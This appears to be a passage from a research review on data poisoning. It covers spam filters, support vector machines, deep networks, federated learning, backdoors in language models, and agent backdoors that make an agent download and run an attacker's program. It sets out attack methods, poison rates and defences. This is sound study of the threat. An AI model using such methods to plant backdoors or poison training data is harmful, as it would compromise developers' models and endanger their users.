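Random labelling mistakes are much less harmful. If a worker mislabels 20% of emails at random, each kind of invoice still carries the right label about 80% of the time, and a learner with enough data can learn the majority label. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises the known result that many efficient learning methods can be modified to reach any desired accuracy, provided the rate of random errors is below one half by some fixed margin. An attacker does more harm with the same number of wrong labels by concentrating them on one kind of email.

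Kearns and Li also showed that a learner choosing from a finite set of rules that includes the correct one can keep its error to roughly four times the poison rate $b$, or 20% when $b$ is 5%. It does this by picking the rule that disagrees least with a large sample, although finding that rule may take impractically long. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed to approach the limit grows with the inverse square of the remaining distance to it, so halving that distance can require four times as many examples.

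The limit is far stricter for a learner that learns from only one class of examples, such as a filter trained on legitimate mail alone. Kearns and Li showed that, for rules that check a combination of $n$ yes-or-no features, such a learner can guarantee an error below $e$ only if the poison rate is below $e/(n-1)$. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the examples can prevent that guarantee.

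These results limit what a developer can promise, but they can't be used to predict the damage from an actual attack. The proof assumes a common input whose correct label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, whereas real invoices usually resemble other invoices. The limit applies even to the best possible learner, and ordinary training methods can do much worse.

### Choosing the most damaging examples

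An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to anticipate how the victim will train. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{P}\; L(V, w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*=\arg\min_{w}\; L(T\cup P,\, w)$$

Here $T$ is the clean training data, $P$ is the set of poisoned examples, $w$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L$ measures error. On the inner level, the victim chooses the parameters $w^*$ that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples that maximize the error of $w^*$ on $V$, a separate set of clean examples. This is difficult because a poisoned example affects the error on $V$ only through training, so the attacker must work out how the trained parameters would change if the example were slightly different.

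For SpamBayes, the inner level is little more than counting. Nelson and colleagues note that adding a word to a poisoned email doesn't affect the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look more legitimate. The best poisoned email therefore contains every word that the victim's real mail might contain. The dictionary emails, which ruined the filter at a poison rate of about 1%, approximate this in practice. They worked even though the attackers could not write their own email headers. In a simulation of the ideal attack, which used every possible word, the filter soon marked all legitimate mail as spam.

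The limit for one poisoned email per hundred clean ones is an error of 1%, so SpamBayes did far worse than theory requires. However, that poison rate is measured in messages, and SpamBayes learns from words. Judging by Nelson and colleagues' word counts, the long poisoned emails supplied roughly three-quarters of all the words in the training set, so the attacker controlled much more of what SpamBayes learned from than the poison rate suggests.

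In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a model whose response is harder to predict. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, subject to a penalty for training examples on the wrong side. Only examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side determine its position, so one badly placed example can move it.

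The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. They then calculate which small change to the example would most increase the error on $V$, make that change, retrain the model, and repeat until the gains are negligible. The calculation works because the boundary moves smoothly as the poisoned example changes, as long as the same training examples still determine the boundary.

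Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show in detail, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. To make one such image, the attack started with a 7 labelled "1" and gradually straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less harm.

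This is a severe result from poisoning one image in a hundred, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data. The training set was also tiny, and results varied a lot between runs. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the attack on 7s and 1s with larger training sets, keeping poisoned images at 3% of the clean ones. The attack became less effective as the sets grew.

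### Why deep networks are harder to degrade

Mislabelled images hardly affect deep networks. When Lu and colleagues added three mislabelled digits for every hundred clean ones, logistic regression, a simple model, lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while a convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, lost 0.01 points. Even when they added as many mislabelled digits as clean ones, the network lost only 0.07 points, possibly because a large network has enough parameters to memorise the mislabelled ones without changing its answers for other images.

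Choosing better poison for these models takes a lot of computation. No simple formula gives a deep network's response to a changed example, and retraining the network after every small adjustment takes too long. An older method that creates poisoned images one by one took 2,153 hours against the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce all the poisoned images at once by altering real images and keeping their correct labels. They first taught it to reproduce real images, so that the poison would look normal, and then updated it using an estimate of how the victim's parameters would respond to the altered images. The attack took 75 hours and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points. It did more harm on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, where a larger network called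 ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points. That attack took 162 hours, with the work split across eight graphics processors.

A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that these modest losses were partly due to weak attacks. Their new method starts from a bad model, which the attacker makes by directly altering the parameters of a good one. The attacker then looks for poison that would lead training to that bad model. Each training example pulls the parameters in some direction, and training settles where the pulls cancel out:

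$$g_{\text{clean}} + r\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average pulls of the clean and poisoned examples on the bad model's parameters, and $r$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. The clean data pulls the bad model back towards a good one, so the poison has to pull equally hard in the opposite direction.

In logistic regression, a single example's pull in the relevant direction can't exceed about 0.28. If the clean data pulls back with an average strength of 0.028, the attacker needs at least $0.028/0.28 = 0.1$ poisoned examples per clean one, or ten per hundred. With fewer, no choice of poison leads to the particular model the attacker wants. Least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, has no such threshold. One extreme point can pull on the line as hard as the attacker likes, so any amount of poison can be enough.

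For the bad models in the experiments, the estimated thresholds ranged from about one to two and a half poisoned images per clean image. An attacker would rarely control that much data, but the threshold applies only to reaching one exact model. Much less poison still caused a good part of the accuracy loss. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data.

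| Model and images | Clean accuracy | Wrong labels, 3% | 2022 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.8 | about 23 | 67.0 |
| Simple neural network, digits | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
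| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | not tested | 4.4 | 13.2 | 20.2 |

A loss of a few points can be serious for an accurate model. The 2022 attack doubled ResNet-18's error rate, from about 5% to 10.6%, and the 2023 attack raised it to nearly 19%. The proof's worst-case limit at this poison rate is a 3% error rate. The convolutional network was below that limit after the 2022 attack, with errors on only about 2% of digits, because digits are much easier to learn than the worst case.

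Adding more poison also brings diminishing returns. When the 2023 attack used 33 times as much poisoned data, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by less than five further percentage points. An attacker who can poison a few per cent of the training data may therefore gain little from poisoning more.

Simple precautions reduce these losses. In the 2023 digit experiments, the poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the range of normal images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the convolutional network's accuracy loss fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points. Adding a filter that discards examples with an unusual effect on the parameters reduced it to 4.4. Against the weaker 2022 attack, whose images already looked normal, the same filter reduced the loss only from 1.1 to 1.0 points.

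The attackers in both papers also knew the victim's training data and designed the poison for the victim's type of model. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested poison made for one model on another. Poison made for the convolutional network worked about as well on the two simpler models as poison made specially for them, but poison made for the simpler models lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. An attacker without access to the victim's model would therefore do best to develop the poison on a model at least as complex as the target.

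### False updates in federated learning

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can falsify the update it sends to the server without poisoning any examples. If the server averages all updates, a single extreme one can move the average a long way. Researchers have therefore designed merging rules that resist outliers. One takes the median of the values received for each parameter. Another, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. A third, Krum, picks the single update closest to its neighbours.

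*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to defeat these rules. The attacker estimates which way honest training would move each parameter, then sends values that push it the other way without standing out.

Suppose honest training would raise a parameter, and eight honest devices propose the values 1 to 8 for it, which average 4.5. Two compromised devices each send 0.9. The server drops the two lowest and the two highest values, which removes both false values but also the honest 7 and 8. The remaining values, 1 to 6, average only 3.5. The attacker repeats this for every parameter in every round of training, and the errors build up.

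Fang and colleagues simulated 100 devices, of which the attacker controlled 20. The attacker saw only the data and updates on those 20 and used them to estimate the range of honest values. On handwritten digits, the neural network's error rose from 11% to 75% with Krum, from 6% to 28% with the median, and from 6% to 14% with the trimmed mean. When the same 20 devices instead trained on wrong labels, the error rates were 10%, 16% and 7%. The attack did more harm when the devices' data differed more, probably because honest updates then varied more and left more room for false ones.

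In these tests, the attacks were effective only when the attacker controlled more than 10% to 15% of the devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that controlling such a large share is unrealistic in large systems. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which learns to predict the next word in this way, had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its participants would be 250 million phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

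Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares of compromised devices, using their own stronger attacks. They separated attackers who can only feed wrong data to the app from attackers who control the update itself. When the first kind compromised 0.1% of devices and the server used plain averaging, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on a handwriting task and from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, and barely changed on a set of purchase records. When the server used a merging rule that resists outliers, either kind of attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of devices compromised.

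They concluded that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with simple defences. The evidence supports this well for systems that have such a defence, but it is less convincing for plain averaging, which according to the paper was the only rule in practical use at the time. When only 0.01% of devices sent false updates, accuracy under plain averaging fell by ten points on the handwriting task and nine on the purchase records. For an app with a billion installations, that share is 100,000 phones, which is a lot for an attacker to take over but far fewer than 250 million.

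Simple defenses can limit the damage from poisoning. In norm bounding, the server measures the overall size of each update and shrinks any that exceed a fixed maximum. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this protected models as well as much more complex rules did. Limiting how many examples each participant may contribute was also highly effective against attacks that use wrong data, because they rely on large amounts of it.

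The two papers disagree more about who could carry out attacks than about how well the attacks work. An attacker might realistically control 20 of 100 devices in a small system that anyone can join, by registering fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered false updates unlikely in groups of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is a judgement about how members will behave, which also depends on whether they compete. Attacks that only feed in wrong data failed completely in such groups, even against plain averaging of updates.

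### Measurements on language models

Research on poisoning language models has mostly studied backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoor takes a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, about 250, regardless of how much training data there is. Damage to a model's overall accuracy seems to depend instead on the share of the training data that is poisoned.

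Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this directly. They trained pairs of language models that were identical except that a share $b$ of one model's training text was corrupted. They then compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on clean text that neither model had seen. The relative increase $\Delta$ in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

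$$\Delta \approx C\,b^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how harmful small amounts of poison are. Under standard assumptions it should be 2, because a small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to $b$, and near the best model the loss grows with the square of that shift. If $a = 2$, cutting the poison rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the damage 10,000-fold. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

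Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is rare but informative examples. A learner can protect itself by limiting the influence of extreme examples, but it then learns less from the genuine ones. In a simplified regression model that can be solved exactly, this trade-off leads to two exponents. For one setting of how common extreme examples are, the exponent is 0.6 when the amount of data stays in proportion to the size of the model, and about 1.33 when data is plentiful. The same 100-fold cut in poison would reduce the damage only about 16-fold in the first case, but about 460-fold in the second. They present the extension to real language models as a hypothesis.

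In the experiments, larger models had both a larger $C$ and a larger $a$. A larger $a$ makes damage grow faster as the poison rate rises and shrink faster as it falls. If these fits also hold at low rates, a larger model would be damaged less than a smaller one below some poison rate and more above it. The experiments used more poison than studies of backdoors do, so they provide little evidence about very low rates.

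Perplexity is an average, and false text can harm some abilities much more than others. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), eight language models learned false facts and then played a game in which the right choice can depend on a fact such as a country's capital. Their accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B's fell the most, from 88.1% to 61.7%. Its share of choices that matched the false fact rose by only 10.3 points, so most of its additional errors were of other kinds.

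However, the damage was concentrated in questions that depended on the false fact. In a closer look at one small model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the false capital changed the right answer, but rose from 73.1% to 76.2% on questions where it made no difference. This kind of attack is closer to targeted poisoning, although a developer who tracks only the overall score would see what looks like a general decline.

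*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports similarly uneven results after further training on poisoned text. Scores dropped severely on a test of common sense, changed comparatively little on alignment tests, and rose on logic problems. A developer who relied on the logic test would have thought the model had improved.

Filters and the volume of training data protect large language models against general damage from outsiders. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), an attacker would need about 60 million documents of the length used in the backdoor study to supply 1% of them. If only 0.13% of planted comments reached the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to post about 46 billion comments, each as long as one of those documents. Junk filters help keep that rate low, and they would probably catch random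 nonsense even more often than the fluent comments in the estimate.

An attacker can poison a given percentage of a small dataset more easily than the same percentage of a large one. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 1% is only 100 examples, which one dishonest contractor could write.

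## How can an attacker control a model's outputs while its accuracy looks normal?

A hundred poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, though they would probably do little to its overall accuracy. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model misbehaves only when its input contains the attacker's trigger.

### How a model learns a backdoor

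Consider a simple filter that blocks abusive posts on a website. It has a weight for every word, adds up the weights of the words in a post, and blocks the post if the total is above zero. One of the words is a nonsense word that no ordinary user writes. The total is then

$$\text{score} = s + v\,t$$

where $s$ is the sum of the weights of the ordinary words, $v$ is the weight of the nonsense word, and $t$ is 1 if the post contains that word and 0 if it doesn't.

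An attacker adds to the training data abusive posts that contain the nonsense word and are labelled "harmless". To fit these posts, training lowers the weights of all their words, including the insults. The original abusive posts push the insults' weights back up. None of the original posts contains the nonsense word, so its weight $v$ keeps falling until it outweighs the insults. Anyone can then get an abusive post past the filter by adding the nonsense word. In posts without the word, $t$ is 0, so $v$ has no effect.

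A neural network has no separate weight for the trigger, but training also pushes it to misbehave only after the trigger, because that fits both the poisoned and the clean examples. Misbehaving on every input would fit the poisoned examples but get the clean ones wrong.

Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. If 950 of 1,000 abusive posts with the nonsense word get through, the attack success rate is 95%, while clean accuracy may be the same as before the attack. The developer normally sees only clean accuracy, because ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger. Even if one test post in 10,000 did contain it, the backdoor could lower measured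 accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The filter also suggests why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Each poisoned post lowers $v$ a little, and clean posts don't change it. Ten times as many clean posts would make training longer but wouldn't raise $v$ again. The effect is less clear-cut in real networks, because the same parameters serve many different inputs and later clean training can erode a backdoor.

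### Single inputs, groups and subjects

Poisoning that targets a single input, such as Carlini and colleagues' attack on a chosen picture, needs no trigger, but the attacker must know before training which input will matter.

An attacker can also target a whole group of inputs, such as loan applications from one town. Suppose these applications make up 2% of the test data and the model's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94%, which a developer might attribute to chance. Breaking the results down by town would reveal the problem, but the developer would have to think to do this.

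For a language model, the group is often a subject, such as a vaccine or a brand. The attack then affects ordinary users who ask about that subject, and nobody has to send a trigger. These attacks overlap with backdoors, because a backdoor's trigger can be a feature of the text instead of a fixed phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives the example of an attack on users from one socio-economic group, who would set off the backdoor themselves because their prompts share a way of writing.

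### The 250-document study

That paper, published in October 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, is best known for its experiments with a fixed phrase. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and they repeated every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

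Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers had the models continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Random text has a very high perplexity, so they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

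The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked at least as well on the largest. Results published by Anthropic show that with 250 documents, perplexity rose last and least in the smallest model, with a final rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 in all four models.

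The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They summarised the outcome with a fitted curve, in which $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole fine-tuning set:

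$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The size of the dataset hardly matters in this formula. If the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would also fit their data, so this one may not hold beyond their experiments.

One of the Llama models was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the fine-tuning caused this drop, not the backdoor, since a model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data scored only 50%.

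### What 250 documents do not do

Some press reports gave the impression that 250 documents can ruin a language model. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* stated that this many "can disrupt models regardless of their size", although it also mentioned the trigger. Nolan (2025) was clearer in Fortune, describing a backdoor that a specific phrase activates.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote coherent text. On each of eight standard benchmarks, a model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean model. The experiments don't show that 250 documents make a model worse in general.

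General damage from so little poison would probably be too small to measure. In the simplified model of Halder and colleagues, the slower of the two declines described earlier has an exponent of 0.6. If that exponent still held at very low poison rates, a rate of 0.00016% would do about 190 times less general damage than a rate of 1%. To make a chatbot useless for all its users through the backdoor, an attacker would have to get the trigger into all their conversations.

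The study is also weaker evidence about finished chatbots than about models fresh from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. The German backdoor faded when the researchers trained the models further on examples of German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rate fell almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not include the right examples.

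Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers is getting material into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found that whether a backdoor formed depended on the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples, not their share, which suggests that a developer can't prevent one by adding clean data. The clean examples instead helped ensure that the backdoor activated only when its trigger was present.

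*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 600 poisoned examples, which were meant to produce a certain persona whenever a prompt contained the name Michael, and varied the amount of clean data. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the persona appeared in at most 8.3% of answers to prompts with the name. With 20,000, it appeared in 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for the other, even though the poison's share of the data had fallen from more than a third to about 3%. Prompts with other names rarely produced the persona.

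This happened only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. In a related experiment, general instruction data, such as a developer might use to train an assistant, almost never led to the persona. A likely explanation is that when training includes many examples of the same task without the name and with normal answers, only the name predicts the persona. Without such examples, the model probably learns a weaker link between the two.

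### Four goals in one experiment

A year before the 250-document study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether poison from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

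They used this design for four attacks, each on separate models. The four correspond roughly to the four goals in the NIST taxonomy.

| Attack | Closest NIST goal | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Availability | Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Privacy | Repeat the prompt, including any hidden instructions | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
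| Jailbreaking | Misuse | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Integrity | Prefer a chosen product or state a chosen falsehood | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

Denial of service can also be used without hostile intent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could put the trigger on their own web pages, so that a chatbot that fetches a page can't produce a useful answer from it. Denial of service was also the most robust of the four attacks. It survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

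For context extraction, the researchers compared the backdoor with a hand-written request for a clean model to reveal its prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more than the request did, and its advantage grew when the attacker could try several times.

The jailbreak failed because the trigger often turned the models' answers into incoherent text instead of harmful advice. The researchers suspected that their models had too little training to learn such a complex pattern. If so, the result is weak evidence that the attack would fail on more capable models.

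Belief manipulation was the only one of the four attacks without a trigger. The poison was a set of conversations in which an assistant always preferred, say, one printer brand to another, or gave the wrong answer about which of two rivers was longer. The researchers measured the effect by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice. This test is more sensitive than counting what the model writes, so it could detect a bias too weak for users to notice. Companies have a commercial interest in even a slight bias towards their products.

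A separate team later repeated the context extraction and denial-of-service attacks on a model with a billion parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that both triggers worked and that, when neither was present, the model behaved much like its clean counterpart.

However, 0.1% of a dataset is a lot for an outsider to poison. Zhang and colleagues argued that it was practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset and an attacker might alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.28% of all the text. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of a newer dataset at only 0.067% of documents. The same calculation gives 0.004%, which would be enough for the gibberish attack but is far below the rate at which Zhang and colleagues tested the other three attacks.

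### False medical claims

A study in Nature Medicine tested poisoning on medical information, where errors can hurt people. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, used The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles containing false claims about vaccines. The team used AI to write all 150,000 of the study's false medical articles within 24 hours.

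Harmful content in the resulting model's answers rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* specifies that these were answers to adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how often a patient with an ordinary question would get bad advice. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. General benchmarks contain few questions about vaccines, if any, so they can't detect a change confined to that topic. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that hospital staff who notice the fault could mistake it for an attack on the running system, although the damage was done during training.

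The effect was small compared with that of a backdoor. The 250 documents in the gibberish study reliably made models write nonsense, with about 420,000 tokens, less than half as many as the vaccine articles. But those models' training data had no other examples of what should follow the trigger, whereas The Pile includes much medical research that contradicts false claims about vaccines.

### Backdoors in agents

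The gibberish backdoor affects only text. An agent can also edit files and run commands, so an attacker who controls it can do more damage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in web text could plant a backdoor in an agent. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled.

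The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare symbols, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. An attacker could use this second kind of trigger to target one organisation's users without contacting them.

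The file path worked far better than the rare symbols. In the largest model, it triggered the command for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% for the symbols. These figures count a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7% figure. An attacker may need only one success, but the agent could still behave normally most of the time when it meets the trigger.

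Tests without the trigger revealed almost nothing about the backdoor. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. Testing the trigger right after pre-training would also have been misleading, because it still rarely worked. Its success rate rose once clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests and give commands.

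The wording of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact were much more effective than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. With the file path, the rates for the largest model were 92.7% for the documents and 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but contains nothing that would correct a false fact. If that is right, Zhang and colleagues, who used sample conversations, may have underestimated what pre-training poison can do.

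With the rare symbols and a poison rate of 0.0005%, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. That rate amounted to 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250-document study. The two experiments differ in several ways, including that the gibberish models were not fine-tuned afterwards, but the comparison suggests that a few hundred documents are not enough for every behaviour.

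Findings on the effect of model size also conflict. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as the models got larger. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brand preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in their two largest. The kind of poison may explain the difference, because fine-tuning data rarely includes a particular trigger but does contain many examples of how an assistant should answer questions and compare things. Neither team tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

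### Why control usually takes less poison, and where it doesn't

An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy has to counteract the clean data, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, so more clean data requires more poison. Clean data doesn't counteract a trigger that never occurs in it, so the attacker only needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger.

Kearns and Li's limit, solved for the poison rate, leads to a similar conclusion. To make an input undecidable that accounts for a share $e$ of the clean data, an attacker needs a poison rate of

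$$b = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

The attacker needs a poison rate of 9.1% to cause confusion over 10% of all inputs, but only about 0.01% for an input that makes up 0.01% of the data. For a nonsense word that nobody uses, $e$ is zero, so the clean data sets no minimum poison rate.

The formula also shows why it can take a lot of text to control what a model says about a popular subject. If a subject accounts for 0.01% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens. An attacker who had to add as many false ones would need more than 2,000 times as much text as the 250 documents contained, and the amount would grow with the dataset. A new product with only 50 web pages about it would be a much easier target. Language models don't follow the worst case in the proof exactly, and the vaccine study got a measurable effect from a small amount of text, but the effect was modest, which is consistent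 with these proportions.

Controlling outputs is also harder when the behaviour is complex, as with the failed jailbreak, or when the developer processes the data before training. Some developers, for example, have a language model rewrite web text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish documents and documents meant to make a model repeat its instructions. About two-thirds of planted claims about brands survived, because they read like ordinary sentences.

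In some systems, lowering overall accuracy is easier than controlling particular outputs. Nelson and colleagues needed a smaller share of the emails to ruin SpamBayes than to block particular messages, although the dictionary emails they used to ruin it were far longer. Federated learning with plain averaging has a similar weakness, because a single extreme update can shift every parameter.

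## When does it pay to damage a competitor's model?

Companies in the same market often hold similar data, so each could get a better model by training a shared one through federated learning. But any participant can damage the shared model by sending false updates. Whether this is profitable depends on how much the company gains when its rivals' models get worse, and on whether it can avoid the damage itself.

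### A game of pooled estimates

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues modelled this choice as a game in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023). In the simplest version, each firm wants to estimate an average from a limited number of measurements. Suppose four taxi firms want to know how long an average trip in their city takes. Each has timed 100 trips, and trip times typically differ from the average by about ten minutes (a variance of 100). The firms serve the same kinds of customers, so their data don't differ systematically.

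A firm's error is the expected squared difference between its estimate and the true average. A firm that uses only its own trips has an error of 100/100 = 1.00. If all four firms send their averages to a server that averages them, the result is an average over 400 trips, and the error falls to 0.25.

Because the firms compete, each also benefits when its rivals' estimates are poor. Dorner and colleagues gave firm $i$ the reward

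$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_j-\lambda_i e_i$$

where $N$ is the number of firms, $e_i$ is the firm's own error, and the first term is the average error of its rivals. The number $\lambda_i$ states how much the firm cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. At $\lambda_i=1$ it cares equally about both.

Suppose one firm adds random noise with variance 16 to the average it sends. The server divides the sum of the four messages by four, which divides the noise's variance by 16 and leaves 1. Rivals who trust the pooled result have an error of 1.25, which is worse than if they had stayed out. The saboteur knows what noise it added, so it can subtract its effect from the pooled result and keep its own error at 0.25.

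The rivals can protect themselves by relying partly on their own data. If the noise has variance $v$, a rival that gives its own average a weight of $\beta$ and the pooled result a weight of $1-\beta$ has the error

$$e=(1-\beta)^2\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{v}{16}\right)+\beta^2+2\beta(1-\beta)\frac{1}{4}$$

The last term is there because the pool includes the rival's own trips, so the errors of the two estimates are correlated. With $v=16$, the best weight is about 0.57, which gives an error of 0.68. The rival would have an error of 1.00 on its own, so it still uses the pool.

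| Variance of the noise | Error of a rival that trusts the pool | Best weight on own data | Error with the best weight | Saboteur's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 10.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 100.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

### Why sabotage has no stable level

In this game, the saboteur faces no penalty for adding noise. If the rivals give the pool any weight, more noise raises both their error and the saboteur's reward. The rivals respond by giving the pool less weight, but as long as the noise is finite, ignoring the pool completely is never their best choice, so the saboteur always has a reason to add more.

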